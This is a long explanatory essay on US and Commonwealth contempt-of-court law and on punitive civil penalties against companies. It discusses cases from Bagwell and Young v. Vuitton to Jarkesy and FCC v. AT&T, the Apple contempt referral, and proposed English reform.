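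That line doesn't work for a company, which cannot go to prison. In *Muniz v. Hoffman* (1975), a judge sitting without a jury fined a union local $10,000 for picketing in breach of an injunction obtained by the NLRB. The Supreme Court rejected the union's argument that the offence was serious because federal law then defined a petty offence as one with a fine of no more than $500. The local had about 13,000 members, so the fine came to about 77 cents each, which the Court did not consider a large enough deprivation to require a jury.

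*Muniz* did not say how large a fine must be to give the defendant a right to a jury. In 1989 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and neighbouring states, held that a company is entitled to a jury if the fine exceeds $100,000, however rich the company is. Below that, the right depends on how the fine would affect the company's finances. The case concerned a $500,000 fine on the film studio Twentieth Century Fox for breaking a 1951 antitrust decree, which barred it from making cinemas take unwanted films to get popular ones. In *Bagwell*, the Supreme Court called fines of $52 million on a union unquestionably serious but again declined to set a threshold.

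Because section 401 sets no maximum penalty, courts judge how serious a contempt is by the sentence actually imposed. A judge can therefore try a company without a jury by keeping the fine low. In the Second Circuit, any fine large enough to matter to a company of Apple's size would require a jury trial.

A federal statute also gives the right to a jury trial to people whose disobedience was a separate crime. The right does not apply to disobedience of orders that the United States won in its own lawsuits, so it is little help to a company that has defied a federal regulator.

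In *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a jury must find beyond reasonable doubt any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine. A gas company had stored mercury in Rhode Island without a permit. The statute allowed a fine of up to $50,000 for each day of violation. The jury convicted the company but was not asked how many days the violation had lasted. The judge calculated a maximum of $38.1 million from all 762 days in the charge, then imposed a $6 million fine and $12 million in community service obligations. The company argued that the verdict established only one day of violation, for a maximum of $50,000, and the Court ruled in its favour.

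The ruling matters most for offences with daily fines. Section 401 has no maximum fine to raise, so on its face the ruling changes little for criminal contempt. But a general federal statute can set the maximum fine for a crime at twice what the defendant gained from it. Lower courts disagree about how the general sentencing statutes apply to contempt. If a court applied the twice-the-gain maximum, the jury would have to decide how much the company gained by disobeying.

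### What a company can keep from prosecutors

A company charged with criminal contempt has most of the rights of a human defendant, but not the privilege against self-incrimination, which the Supreme Court limited to human beings in 1906.

The difference is greatest for documents. A company must hand over internal emails and presentations even if they prove its guilt. The Supreme Court held in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that the employee who keeps the records must produce them even if they incriminate that employee too. Prosecutors may not, however, use the act of producing them as evidence against the employee personally. Executives can refuse to testify about their own conduct, but the company cannot stop others from testifying.

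Since wilfulness depends on what people in the company knew, these records may be the best evidence in the case. A company can still withhold confidential legal advice, and may be tempted to define such advice broadly. Apple claimed legal privilege for about 57,000 documents in the Epic case, according to Epic Games (2026). It withdrew about 42% of its claims when it had to review them again (U.S. District Court, 2025). The judge remarked that adding a lawyer's name to a document does not make it privileged.

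A company that argues it acted in good faith because its lawyers approved the plan will usually have to waive attorney-client privilege and disclose their advice.

### Who prosecutes

A US attorney, the chief federal prosecutor for a district, may see little public benefit in prosecuting someone for disobeying an order from a private lawsuit. For a long time, some judges therefore appointed the lawyers who had won the order to prosecute. In a trademark case brought by the fashion company Polo, reproduced by Law.co, the judge appointed Polo's lawyers partly because they were "fully familiar with this matter", and those lawyers also drafted the charges.

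The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Young v. United States ex rel. Vuitton et Fils S.A.* (1987). A group of handbag sellers had agreed to an injunction against copying Vuitton's trademark. Vuitton's investigators suspected the sellers were still dealing in counterfeits, and a judge appointed Vuitton's lawyer to prosecute them for criminal contempt. He won convictions, with prison sentences of up to five years.

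The Court overturned the convictions because a prosecutor has to serve the public interest, while Vuitton's lawyer also owed loyalty to his client. Vuitton might want to use the threat of prison to extract a better settlement in the civil case. But the Court held that judges may appoint a disinterested private lawyer, because courts would otherwise depend on the executive branch to uphold their authority. A judge should normally ask the government first and appoint someone else only if it refuses. The rulemakers wrote this procedure into Rule 42 in 2002.

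Justice Scalia agreed that the convictions could not stand, but on the broader ground that prosecution is an executive power and judges cannot appoint prosecutors at all.

His objection came up again in the case of Steven Donziger, a lawyer who had won a multibillion-dollar judgment against Chevron in Ecuador over oil pollution. In 2014 a federal judge in New York, Lewis Kaplan, found that Donziger had obtained the judgment by fraud. Donziger later disobeyed several of the judge's orders, including one to surrender his computers and phones for copying, because he said the copying would expose his clients' confidences. Judge Kaplan charged him with six counts of criminal contempt in 2019. The US attorney's office declined to prosecute, saying that it lacked the resources, so the judge appointed private lawyers. The lead prosecutor, Rita Glavin, belonged to a firm that had recently represented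 Chevron in other matters.

A different judge tried Donziger without a jury, convicted him on all counts in 2021 and sentenced him to six months. The Second Circuit upheld the convictions 2–1 in 2022. The majority reasoned that the Attorney General could supervise the private prosecutors, so they still answered to the executive branch. In March 2023 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justice Kavanaugh, arguing that judges have no more power to start prosecutions than prosecutors have to decide cases.

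*Young* is still the law despite two dissenting votes. It looks more vulnerable since the Court's June 2026 decision on the removal of FTC commissioners, because a majority that insists on presidential control of civil enforcers may not accept criminal prosecutors chosen by judges.

The Second Circuit's defence of appointing private prosecutors also makes the practice less useful. If they are lawful because the Attorney General can supervise them, an Attorney General who opposes a case can presumably order them to drop it. Appointing one would then help a court when government prosecutors lack interest or resources, but not when the administration wants the company left alone.

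### Pardons

A president can also intervene after a conviction by granting a pardon. In 1923 President Coolidge spared a Chicago bar owner, Philip Grossman, a one-year prison term for selling alcohol in breach of an injunction, provided that he paid his $1,000 fine. A judge jailed Grossman anyway, reasoning that presidents could not pardon contempt of court. In *Ex parte Grossman* (1925), the Supreme Court unanimously held that they could. The Court suggested that impeachment would be the remedy if a president used pardons to strip the courts of their authority.

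In 2017 President Trump pardoned Joe Arpaio, a former Arizona sheriff, less than a month after a judge convicted him of criminal contempt for continuing to detain people on suspicion of being in the country unlawfully after a court told him to stop. In March 2025 Trump also pardoned a company, the owner of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. A court had fined the company $100 million for breaking money-laundering law. Commentators thought it was probably the first pardon of a corporation.

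*Grossman* distinguished criminal contempt from civil contempt, whose purpose is to help the party that won the order. A president therefore probably could not have used a pardon to release Apple from its obligations to Epic. The distinction protects an order less when a federal agency won it, because the administration can stop enforcing it.

### The referral of Apple

In April 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in civil contempt and asked the US attorney in San Francisco to investigate whether criminal proceedings against the company and one of its finance executives were appropriate. She declined to say whether prosecutors should bring a case (The Star, *What's next for Apple after US court's contempt order*, 2025). The US attorney's office would not comment (Bloomberg Government, *Apple Dealt Stinging Court Defeat on App Store Sales Commissions*, 2025).

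As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a charge against Apple or the executive, or of a decision not to bring one. Epic's June 2026 brief to the Supreme Court mentions the referral but no result.

The judge's findings would give prosecutors a good start. She found that Apple had considered at every step whether it was complying, and had chosen revenue over compliance. Courthouse News quotes her finding that Phillip Schiller, a senior executive, urged the company to comply, and that Tim Cook, then its chief executive, sided with the finance team. But she made these findings under the "clear and convincing evidence" standard. A criminal court would have to decide the facts again, this time beyond reasonable doubt.

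Apple's strongest defence would be the one that succeeded for NYNEX. The injunction did not mention commissions, and Koenig reported that the Justice Department has sided with Apple on the 27% rate, so the department could hardly ask a jury to convict Apple for charging it. The department could still build a case on the plain buttons, where it supports the contempt finding, or prosecute the executive for lying under oath, which does not depend on the injunction's wording.

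Prosecutors have reason to wait for the Supreme Court's decision, and the usual five-year limit for federal crimes would give them until at least January 2029. If they decline to prosecute, Judge Gonzalez Rogers might not have to appoint another prosecutor. Rule 42 requires an appointment when the government refuses a court's request to prosecute, and she asked only for an investigation.

### How often it happens

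Federal prosecutors brought 14 cases under section 401 in the first eight months of the 2026 fiscal year (October to May), according to *18 USC Sec. 401*, a page from TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University. That is a rate of about 21 a year. Courts entered six convictions in those eight months, some perhaps in cases from earlier years. The section also covers misbehaviour in the courtroom, and the figures do not separate companies from people, so the number of companies convicted of disobeying an order is probably very small and may well be zero in most years.

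In line with those numbers, Dintzer, a lawyer who discussed the Apple referral with TechTarget, called criminal contempt an "extraordinary remedy" that a lawyer could go an entire career without encountering.

Even the Justice Department's Criminal Division may settle for late compliance. Vercel, a web hosting company, failed to disclose information required by a federal search warrant until a magistrate judge made a preliminary finding of contempt. The department ended the contempt proceedings after Vercel complied, admitted wrongdoing and accepted responsibility for the costs it had caused the government.

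## Telling coercion from punishment

A judge who wants to fine a disobedient company has to decide early whether the fine will coerce or punish, because only punishment requires a criminal proceeding. If the judge chooses the wrong procedure, an appeals court can throw out the fine even if nobody disputes that the company disobeyed.

### From Gompers to Hicks

The American test comes from *Gompers v. Bucks Stove & Range Co.* (1911). Samuel Gompers led the American Federation of Labor, which was boycotting a stove manufacturer. A court ordered the federation to stop promoting the boycott, but Gompers continued, and a judge sentenced him to twelve months in jail in a civil proceeding.

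The Supreme Court overturned the sentence because it was a punishment, which required a criminal proceeding. Gompers could not shorten his term, even by promising to obey in future. The Court contrasted him with someone jailed for refusing to hand over property, who "carries the keys of his prison in his own pocket" because he can leave as soon as he hands it over.

The Court gave two other signs of a civil sanction: it benefits the party that won the order, and it usually responds to a refusal to do something required rather than to a forbidden act. The Court admitted that cases would not always fit. For example, punishing one boycott discourages the next, which helps the manufacturer, and jailing someone until he obeys also upholds the court's authority.

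Later decisions applied the test to fixed sentences and fines. In 1947 the Court treated a flat fine of only $50 as criminal because the person fined could do nothing to reduce it. But in 1966 it treated a two-year sentence as civil because the prisoner could go free earlier by testifying.

*Hicks v. Feiock* (1988) concerned a California father, Phillip Feiock, who had fallen behind on child support. A judge found him in contempt on five counts and sentenced him to 25 days in jail, but suspended the sentence and put him on probation on condition that he keep up his payments. California law presumed that he could afford to pay unless he proved otherwise. The state could put that burden on him in a civil case but not in a criminal one.

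The Supreme Court held that the classification depends on the character of the sanction, not on what a state or its judges call it. It sent the case back for the California court to decide whether Feiock could have ended the sentence by paying everything he owed, which would make the sanction civil.

### The $52 million fine on the mine workers

The Court faced a much harder case in *International Union, United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994). During a 1989 strike, two coal companies obtained an injunction from a Virginia court against the miners' union. It barred the union from blocking entrances, threatening employees, throwing objects and scattering "jackrocks", which puncture tyres. It also limited the number of pickets and required the union to post supervisors at picket sites.

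In May the judge found 72 violations, fined the union $642,000 and announced fines for future breaches of $100,000 for each violent one and $20,000 for each non-violent one. At seven more hearings between June and December, the judge found more than 400 further violations and imposed over $64 million in fines, about $12 million for the companies and about $52 million for the state and the two counties most affected by the strike. The judge required proof beyond reasonable doubt, but considered the fines civil and refused the union a jury.

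The union and the companies then settled and jointly asked the judge to cancel the fines. The judge cancelled the $12 million owed to the companies but not the other $52 million, and appointed a lawyer, John Bagwell, to collect it. Virginia's highest court upheld the fines as civil. It reasoned that the union had known the fine for each breach and could have avoided paying anything by obeying.

The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Criminal statutes also announce their penalties in advance, and anyone can avoid those penalties by obeying the law. A coercive fine must let the company reduce or avoid payment by complying after the court has found it in contempt. Once the union had blocked an entrance, it owed $20,000 and could do nothing to reduce the debt.

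The Court also rejected the union's proposed test, which would have made sanctions criminal for breaking a prohibition and civil for failing to perform a required act. A judge could get around that test by rewording the order, for example from "Do not strike" to "Continue working," which means the same thing.

The justices also required a jury because the violations happened outside the courtroom, over many months and a large part of the state, and judging each one meant weighing disputed evidence. Another reason was that the same judge had written the injunction, which amounted to a code of conduct, and then decided whether the union had broken it and how much it owed. The Court saw less need for criminal safeguards when a judge punishes an outburst in the courtroom, enforces a demand for documents or orders someone to hand over a key.

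The Court did not explain how much weight each of these reasons carries. A fixed fine for past disobedience is plainly criminal after *Bagwell*. It is less clear whether a judge can impose daily fines without a jury to enforce an injunction as complicated as the one against the miners.

Justice Scalia would have answered that question by looking at history. He thought the Court's earlier decisions contained several tests that were hard to reconcile, and that only long practice could justify letting one judge make a rule, decide who broke it and set the penalty. Courts had traditionally used civil contempt to enforce simple orders, such as one to sign a deed, where compliance was easy to see. He would have allowed daily fines to make the union hand over a list of its picket supervisors, but he considered using them to enforce the rest of the injunction a novelty.

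Justice Ginsburg, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist, preferred to follow *Gompers*. She wrote that if a fine were civil merely because obedience would have avoided it, every fine would be civil. She also noted that after the settlement, the companies no longer wanted the money and Virginia was collecting it for itself to uphold the dignity of the law, which *Gompers* had identified as a criminal purpose.

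### Four sanctions on one company

Suppose a regulator persuades a federal court to order an energy supplier to shut down a billing system that overcharges customers. The supplier keeps the system running, and the judge considers four sanctions.

| Sanction | Classification | State of the law |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 a day until the supplier shuts the system down | Civil | Settled |
| $100,000 for running the system last week | Criminal | Settled |
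| $1 million, suspended, due if the supplier breaches the order again | Uncertain | Contested |
| Payment to customers of what they lost through the disobedience | Civil | Settled |

The supplier can stop the daily fine by switching off the system, just as Twitter stopped its doubling fine by handing over data. The fine would be harder to classify as coercive if the order required the supplier to "bill customers accurately". The judge would then have to examine thousands of bills to decide whether the fine was still accruing, and the supplier could argue that it was entitled to a jury under *Bagwell*.

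A fixed fine for past disobedience is a punishment, whatever its size, unless it compensates someone. In *United States v. Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization* (1982), a judge had ordered striking air traffic controllers to keep their pickets at least 40 feet from the gates of a control centre. Robert Belanger, a local union president, patrolled within 7 feet of a gate, and the judge fined him $5,000 for civil contempt. The appeals court threw out the fine because it neither compensated anyone nor depended on what Belanger did next. The government objected that people could then disobey freely until a court first found them in contempt, but the court replied that such disobedience could be punished as criminal contempt.

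A suspended fine is difficult to classify because Supreme Court opinions support treating it as either civil or criminal. In 1947 the Court treated the suspended $2.8 million fine on the miners' union as civil, but in a footnote in *Hicks* it described a suspended sentence as criminal. In *Bagwell* it called the comparison between suspended fines and coercive imprisonment "less comfortable", but did not overrule the 1947 decision.

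The two lines of authority are easier to reconcile if whether a suspended fine is civil or criminal depends on what the company must do to avoid paying it. *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* explains in a footnote that the union in the 1947 case could avoid its fine by withdrawing the notice that had ended its labour agreement, along with any similar notices, and telling its members. A $1 million fine that the supplier will owe unless it shuts down the system by Friday is similar, and probably civil. If the supplier has already shut down the system and will owe $1 million if it ever turns it back on, the fine looks much more like Virginia's schedule of fines for future breaches. A judge who wanted to be safe would wait for the second breach and then start a daily fine, or ask prosecutors to bring a criminal case.

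Compensation does not fit the escape test, because the supplier still owes it after complying fully. Courts treat compensation as civil because it repays a loss, so the amount needs evidence. In *Time-Share Systems v. Schmidt* (1986), a business deleted computer files that a court had ordered it to preserve. A Minnesota appeals court upheld an award of $3,000 for legal costs but sent another $2,500 in damages back to the trial court, because nobody had shown what the deletions cost the other side. A regulator can also claim on customers' behalf. In 2004 the Tenth Circuit allowed the Federal Trade Commission to seek consumers' losses through civil contempt, without a jury, from telemarketers who had defied an injunction.

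### Courts that require criminal proof for every contempt

Australia, England and Canada require proof beyond reasonable doubt for both civil and criminal contempt, so judges there do not have to classify the sanction to know which standard of proof applies.

The High Court of Australia settled the point in *Witham v Holloway* (1995). According to LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, the court reasoned that all contempt proceedings can end in punishment. The change was limited. *Sentencing for Contempt of Court* (Adams and Baker, 2023) explains that a judge still decides without a jury, even though the penalty could in theory be life imprisonment. The Federal Court of Australia ruled in 1996 that other procedural differences between civil and criminal contempt remained, and that the "substance and object" of a case determined which procedure applied.

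The building materials company Boral accused a construction union of blockading a site in breach of court orders, and sought documents from the union to prove its involvement. The union tested the limits of *Witham* by objecting that a defendant facing punishment should not have to help prove the case. In 2015 the High Court ruled for Boral because contempt proceedings remain civil despite the criminal standard of proof, as Mondaq's *Corporations beware the High Court delivers contempt 101* explains. An Australian company can therefore be required to hand over evidence against itself and then face a punitive fine without a jury.

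In *Carey v. Laiken* (2015), a lawyer returned money to a client from his trust account even though he knew a court had frozen the client's assets. The Supreme Court of Canada required proof beyond reasonable doubt that the order was clear, that the lawyer knew about it and that he intentionally did what it prohibited. As Lawson Lundell's *But I'm a lawyer…* points out, he did not have to intend to disobey. Judges may decline to find contempt even when all three elements are present, according to an Ontario appeal decision reproduced in *Civil Contempt* (2016). Canada still has a separate category of criminal contempt, which requires public defiance of the court. A company that quietly ignores an order therefore commits civil contempt, but it may commit criminal contempt if it announces that it will ignore the order.

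English law classifies contempt as civil or criminal according to what the person did. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, explains that breaking an order is civil contempt, while any other interference with justice, such as threatening a witness, is criminal contempt. Blocking a mine entrance in breach of an injunction would normally be civil contempt in England, even if the judge wanted only to punish it.

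The higher standard of proof can decide a case. In 1969 the Court of Appeal freed a managing director jailed for failing to give a liquidator his company's books. He said he had thrown them away after a car accident. The judge had disbelieved him, but nobody had proved beyond reasonable doubt that he still had them. In the United States, under *Rylander*, he would have had to produce evidence that he could not comply.

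English judges can also combine coercion and punishment in one sanction. The financier Lars Windhorst repeatedly avoided questioning about the finances of his company, Tennor, which owed a creditor about €27 million. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison but suspended the sentence on conditions that included producing documents. The Court of Appeal upheld the suspended sentence in 2026, according to Solicitors Journal's *Windhorst v ADS Securities* (2026). An American court would first have to decide whether the sentence was more like the 1947 fine or a criminal suspended sentence.

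Prison is not always enough to secure compliance. Lars Steffensen sold shares that he held on trust and defied four successive orders to reveal where the proceeds had gone. In July 2026 a judge sentenced him in his absence to the maximum two years in prison. Solicitors Journal's *DBLP Sea Cow v Steffensen* (2026) reports that enforcement of the $7.1 million judgment against him had by then recovered £119.

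California's contempt rules are closer to those of these countries than to the federal rules. Its courts describe contempt as quasi-criminal and require proof beyond reasonable doubt even in a civil dispute. The usual maximum for each act of contempt is a $1,000 fine and five days in jail, although a judge can also jail someone until they perform an act that they are still able to perform. Epic sued Apple in a federal court in California, so the federal rules applied. In a state court, Epic would have needed stronger proof of contempt, and the usual fine would have been too small to affect Apple.

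### The reform proposed in England and Wales

The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, wants to abolish the distinction between civil and criminal contempt. Its *Contempt of Court Report (Part 1) on Liability* (2025) concluded that the distinction is confusing and "serves little practical purpose". The Commission would replace the two with four categories: breaching a court order or undertaking, publishing material that could seriously prejudice active proceedings, disrupting proceedings, and a general category for other deliberate interference with justice.

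A company that broke an order would be in contempt if the order had been properly served and had carried a warning about contempt. The other side would have to prove this beyond reasonable doubt, as it does now. The company could defend itself by proving that the breach was accidental or resulted from an innocent mistake of fact. Misunderstanding the terms of the order would not count as such a mistake. People who did not know about the order would have a further defence, but only in limited circumstances.

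The Bar Council opposed the change, arguing that the existing categories are easy to understand once learned and that new ones might be more confusing. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, supported abolition, according to Osbornes Law's *Contempt of Court*.

The reform is unfinished, and the old distinction remains in force. The government does not appear to have responded to Part 1. Part 2 will cover the remaining issues, including sanctions and procedure. The Law Commission had planned to publish it in 2026 but now plans to do so in early 2027, with a draft bill, according to its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026).

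Part 2 may bring back a form of the American distinction. In 2024 the Law Commission proposed "interim coercive remedies", which Counsel's *Contempt of court reform* (2024) describes as a quicker way to encourage compliance than full contempt proceedings. A judge might order a company to pay money into court, or seize its assets, until it obeyed. The company's opponent would have to prove contempt only to the ordinary civil standard. Solicitors Journal's *Clarifying contempt of court* doubts that this would save much money, because the opponent would still have to prove every element.

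### Whether the line is illusory

Critics have long argued that coercion and punishment cannot be separated. In *Witham*, the High Court of Australia considered the differences largely illusory. *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* cites several American scholars who agree, including one who called the distinction "conceptually unclear and exceedingly difficult to apply".

The criticism is persuasive when applied to money a company already owes. Twitter could stop its fine from growing by complying, but it could not recover the $350,000 that had accrued by then. A judge imposed that amount for three days' disobedience, without a jury. If the judge had fined Twitter $350,000 after it complied, the company would have paid the same amount for the same conduct, but the fine would have been criminal.

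The best reply is that a company can limit the harm from a mistaken coercive fine. Suppose the judge is wrong about the energy supplier, and its billing system does comply with the order. Under the daily fine, the supplier can switch the system off the next day, pay $100,000 and appeal, whereas under a fixed $52 million fine it can only appeal. Having some control over the cost of a mistake, the supplier needs a jury less. Coercion also has to be quick, because customers keep losing money while the parties prepare for trial.

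This reply is weaker when compliance would ruin the supplier. If the supplier has only one billing system, switching it off for a month could cost far more than the fine. The reply also works only if the supplier can tell what would satisfy the judge, which is easy when the order is to shut down one system but hard when the order is to bill accurately. A regulator that wants to rely on coercive fines should therefore ask for orders that require specific acts by specific dates.

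Raising the standard of proof for every contempt, as Australia did, reduces the risk of a mistaken finding, but courts still need to distinguish coercion from punishment, as Australian courts do for some procedural purposes. There is a real difference between a daily fine that coerces a company to comply and a fine that punishes it for last week's defiance, but the distinction almost disappears when a fine remains suspended indefinitely.

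The Supreme Court was willing to question the civil label in *Bagwell* partly because a single judge had chosen it. The Court generally defers to a legislature's choice of label. If Virginia's legislature had set the same $20,000 and $100,000 penalties by statute and called them civil, the union would have found it much harder to argue that they were criminal.

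## Civil penalties that punish

Unlike the judge in *Bagwell*, a legislature can create a large penalty, call it civil and let the state collect it without a criminal trial.

Suppose a statute sets a civil penalty of $100,000 for each day that an energy supplier runs a billing system its regulator has banned. The supplier runs the system for 90 days, and the government sues for $9 million. If a judge imposed that sum for contempt, it would be a criminal fine, and the supplier could insist on proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Under the statute, the government needs only a preponderance of the evidence. The FTC's daily penalties for breaching an order work this way.

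### Mann's proposal and Coffee's objection

Mann (1992), in *Punitive Civil Sanctions*, placed civil penalties that punish in a "middleground" between civil and criminal law. He thought they were multiplying partly because agencies had gained power and partly because criminal procedure frustrated enforcers. He accused the Supreme Court of using legal fictions to describe these penalties to avoid attaching demanding safeguards to them.

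Mann wanted punitive civil penalties to be larger and more frequent, so that the state would resort to criminal law less often. But he also argued that existing civil procedure protected defendants too weakly, and that this problem would worsen as the penalties grew unless the middle ground between civil and criminal law had its own procedure. A legislature could, for example, require clear and convincing evidence for any penalty above a certain size.

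Coffee (1992), in *Paradigms Lost*, shared Mann's aim of shrinking the criminal law but expected Mann's proposal to expand it. He objected mainly to letting civil and criminal sanctions cover the same conduct. Judges develop civil rules case by case and often leave them vague, which does little harm when the only issue is who should bear a loss. But if the same rule also carries criminal penalties, the criminal law eventually expands with it. Coffee's example was the duty of loyalty that trustees and company directors owe. In the 1970s courts began to treat knowing breaches of this duty as criminal fraud, although Congress had not changed the statute.

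Coffee also thought civil and criminal law serve different purposes. Civil law typically puts a price on useful activities that harm others, such as manufacturing that causes some pollution, while criminal law prohibits conduct that has no social value and condemns those who do it. He therefore wanted civil penalties to replace criminal charges for technical offences, not to be an additional option for enforcers.

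The objection about vague rules is weaker when a company has defied an order, because an order to shut down a named billing system is far more precise than a duty of loyalty. The distinction between prices and prohibitions still matters, because a regulator that has ordered a company to stop does not want it to pay the penalty and carry on. Mann's concern about safeguards also holds whether or not one wants more of these penalties, since the state already uses them widely. But his single procedure might be too simple, since *Multiple Middlegrounds Between Civil and Criminal Law* (Zimring 1992) identified three types of proceeding between the civil and criminal models.

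American courts have decided one right at a time which protections a company gets when it faces punitive civil penalties. They have not created a separate procedure for these penalties.

### A jury decides liability and a judge sets the amount

In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the government accused a property developer of filling in wetlands on a Virginia island without a permit. The Clean Water Act allowed a civil penalty of up to $10,000 a day, and the government asked for the maximum, $22.89 million. The developer admitted placing the fill but denied that the land was wetland, and experts disagreed on whether it was. The judge refused him a jury, heard the case for 15 days and imposed penalties of $325,000.

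The judge suspended $250,000 of that sum on condition that the developer restore a waterway he had filled. The developer replied that he would have to buy back land for more than $700,000 to restore it, so he had no real choice but to pay.

All nine justices agreed that the developer should have had a jury on the question of liability. The Seventh Amendment preserves juries for the kinds of case that English courts of law, as opposed to courts of equity, heard in the eighteenth century. Those courts treated a claim for a civil penalty as a claim for a debt. More importantly, only courts of law could impose a remedy meant to punish. The judge had fined the developer $35,000 over one site that earned him no profit, so the penalty did more than take away his gains.

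But the majority held that a judge could set the amount, reasoning that Congress could have fixed the penalty itself and so could leave the calculation to judges. Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Stevens, disagreed. He pointed out that judges choose the sentence in criminal cases, but only after a jury has found guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. He argued that if the government preferred the lower civil standard, it should accept a civil jury's decision on the amount too.

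The majority's rule favors the government by combining the lower civil standard of proof with a punishment set by a judge, as in criminal cases. In the energy supplier's case, a jury would decide whether the supplier probably ran the banned system, and a judge would then choose a penalty of up to $9 million.

### A civil penalty does not prevent a prosecution

Under *Hudson v. United States* (1997), a company that pays a civil penalty may still face criminal prosecution for the same conduct.

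John Hudson controlled two small-town banks in Oklahoma. The federal bank regulator accused him and two colleagues of lending money to other people when the loans were really for Hudson. They settled in 1989 by paying between $12,500 and $16,500 each and agreeing to stay out of banking. In 1992 prosecutors charged all three with crimes over the same loans. The men argued that this was double jeopardy, because the government had already punished them.

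The Court held that the Constitution forbids only a second *criminal* punishment for the same offence. To decide whether a penalty is criminal, a court first looks at what the legislature intended. If the legislature meant the penalty to be civil, the court will treat it as criminal only on "the clearest proof". The court considers seven factors, such as whether the penalty requires guilty knowledge, whether it has historically been regarded as a punishment and whether it is excessive for its stated purpose.

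The bankers had no such proof. Congress had called the money penalties civil, and the regulator could impose them on people who had acted in good faith. The penalties would deter others, but the Court did not consider that enough to make them criminal.

Eight years earlier, the Court had ruled that a civil penalty far out of proportion to the government's loss could count as a second punishment. In that case, Irwin Halper had overcharged a public health insurance programme by $9 on each of 65 claims, or $585 in total. After a court sentenced him to two years in prison and a $5,000 fine, the government sought another $130,000 in civil penalties. In *Hudson* the Court abandoned its proportionality test as unworkable, because every civil penalty deters to some extent.

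Courts therefore give much more weight to a legislature's label than to a judge's. If breaching an order is also a crime, a company can pay a civil penalty for the breach and then be prosecuted for it. The company can still argue that the civil penalty violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines.

### Penalties decided inside an agency

The case against the developer in *Tull* was heard in court, but many agencies impose penalties through their own hearings, which have no jury. *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) limited that practice.

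The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, accused the investment adviser George Jarkesy and his firm of misleading investors in two funds that had raised about $24 million. The SEC could have sued in federal court, but a 2010 statute let it seek a civil penalty in its own proceedings instead. Its enforcement staff prosecuted the case, an administrative law judge heard it, and the Commission reviewed the judge's decision and imposed a $300,000 penalty. A court reviewing the Commission's decision would have had to accept its factual findings if the evidence sufficiently supported them.

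The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Jarkesy was entitled to a jury. It considered the type of remedy "all but dispositive". The penalties were punitive because the SEC set them according to blame, deterrence and past misconduct, and did not have to give the money to victims. The accusation also closely resembled fraud, which courts had tried with juries for centuries.

The ruling left an exception for "public rights", matters that the government may decide without a court. Recognised examples include taxes, customs, immigration and public benefits. The Court also left in place a 1977 decision that allowed an agency to impose workplace safety penalties without a jury, on the ground that those safety duties had no equivalent in the common law. The Court did not clearly define the limits of the exception. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could threaten more than 200 statutes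 that allow agencies to impose civil penalties.

Companies have since tested how far *Jarkesy* extends. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* (2026) describes one court that stopped the NLRB from seeking consequential damages and another that blocked penalties over tobacco products. A third threw out an FTC cease-and-desist order against a tax company that had advertised "free" tax preparation, although the order imposed no penalty. The article criticises such decisions as careless extensions of *Jarkesy*. Its writer works for Democracy Forward, a legal organisation that supported the government in the next major case, but the FTC decision does go well beyond *Jarkesy*'s reasoning about punitive penalties.

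The Supreme Court is considering the public rights exception in a case about Sun Valley Orchards, a farm that employed seasonal foreign workers. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Justices to Review DOL Agency Judges' Power Over Work Visas*, the farm sued to overturn half a million dollars in penalties set through the Labor Department's in-house system. An appeals court ruled for the farm even though the rules concerned immigration, a traditional public right. A SCOTUSblog headline from 11 November 2026 described the justices as seeing possible "major limits on administrative power". The Court had not ruled by mid-November.

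### Why AT&T and Verizon did not have to pay

On 4 June 2026, in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), the Court upheld a different kind of agency penalty by 8 votes to 1. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone and broadcasting companies. AT&T and Verizon had sold customers' location data through intermediaries to businesses such as roadside assistance services. In 2018 journalists revealed security failures. In one case, a Missouri sheriff had obtained location data after uploading irrelevant documents instead of legal authorisation.

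The FCC sent AT&T and Verizon notices describing the suspected violations and considered their written replies. In 2024 it assessed penalties of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon. Both companies paid and then asked appeals courts to overturn the orders, arguing that they should have had a jury trial first. One court ruled for AT&T, but another ruled against Verizon.

The Supreme Court ruled against both companies because the orders had never obliged them to pay. Chief Justice Roberts gave two main reasons.

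The first was that the FCC cannot enforce such an order itself. It cannot seize assets, place a lien on property, or hold the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. The unpaid sum earns no interest, and the company incurs no further penalty for failing to pay. By contrast, the SEC could have taken Jarkesy's penalty from his wages or tax refunds.

The second reason was that the FCC's findings would not bind a jury. If a company does not pay, the Justice Department may sue within five years. The court then holds a trial *de novo*, in which the government must prove the violation again and the company can dispute both the facts and the FCC's reading of the law.

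The Seventh Amendment requires a jury before the government can compel payment, but not before an agency reaches its own view. The Court therefore treated an FCC penalty order as a required step before a lawsuit, and compared it to the letter that a federal agency gives workers before they can sue for discrimination.

Justice Thomas agreed with this reading for future cases but thought it unfair to the two companies. The FCC had told them that payment "shall be made" within thirty days, and had claimed that it could impose the penalties without a jury. No phone company had ever had a jury trial in one of these collection suits, and several courts had refused to reconsider the FCC's legal conclusions. AT&T and Verizon had paid more than $100 million under protest before the government argued that payment had been voluntary. Thomas would have given them another chance to choose whether to pay.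 The majority did not decide whether they could get a refund.

### A company may decline to pay and wait

Before the decision, companies had long treated these orders as demands for immediate payment, according to Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026). A company that receives one can now lawfully decline to pay and wait for the Justice Department to sue. If the department does not sue within five years, the company never has to pay.

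The order binds nobody, so this is not defiance. The same company would take a much greater risk by ignoring an order to stop selling location data. The ruling concerns an agency's claim for money under one procedure, and it does not make other orders, such as a final FTC cease-and-desist order, optional.

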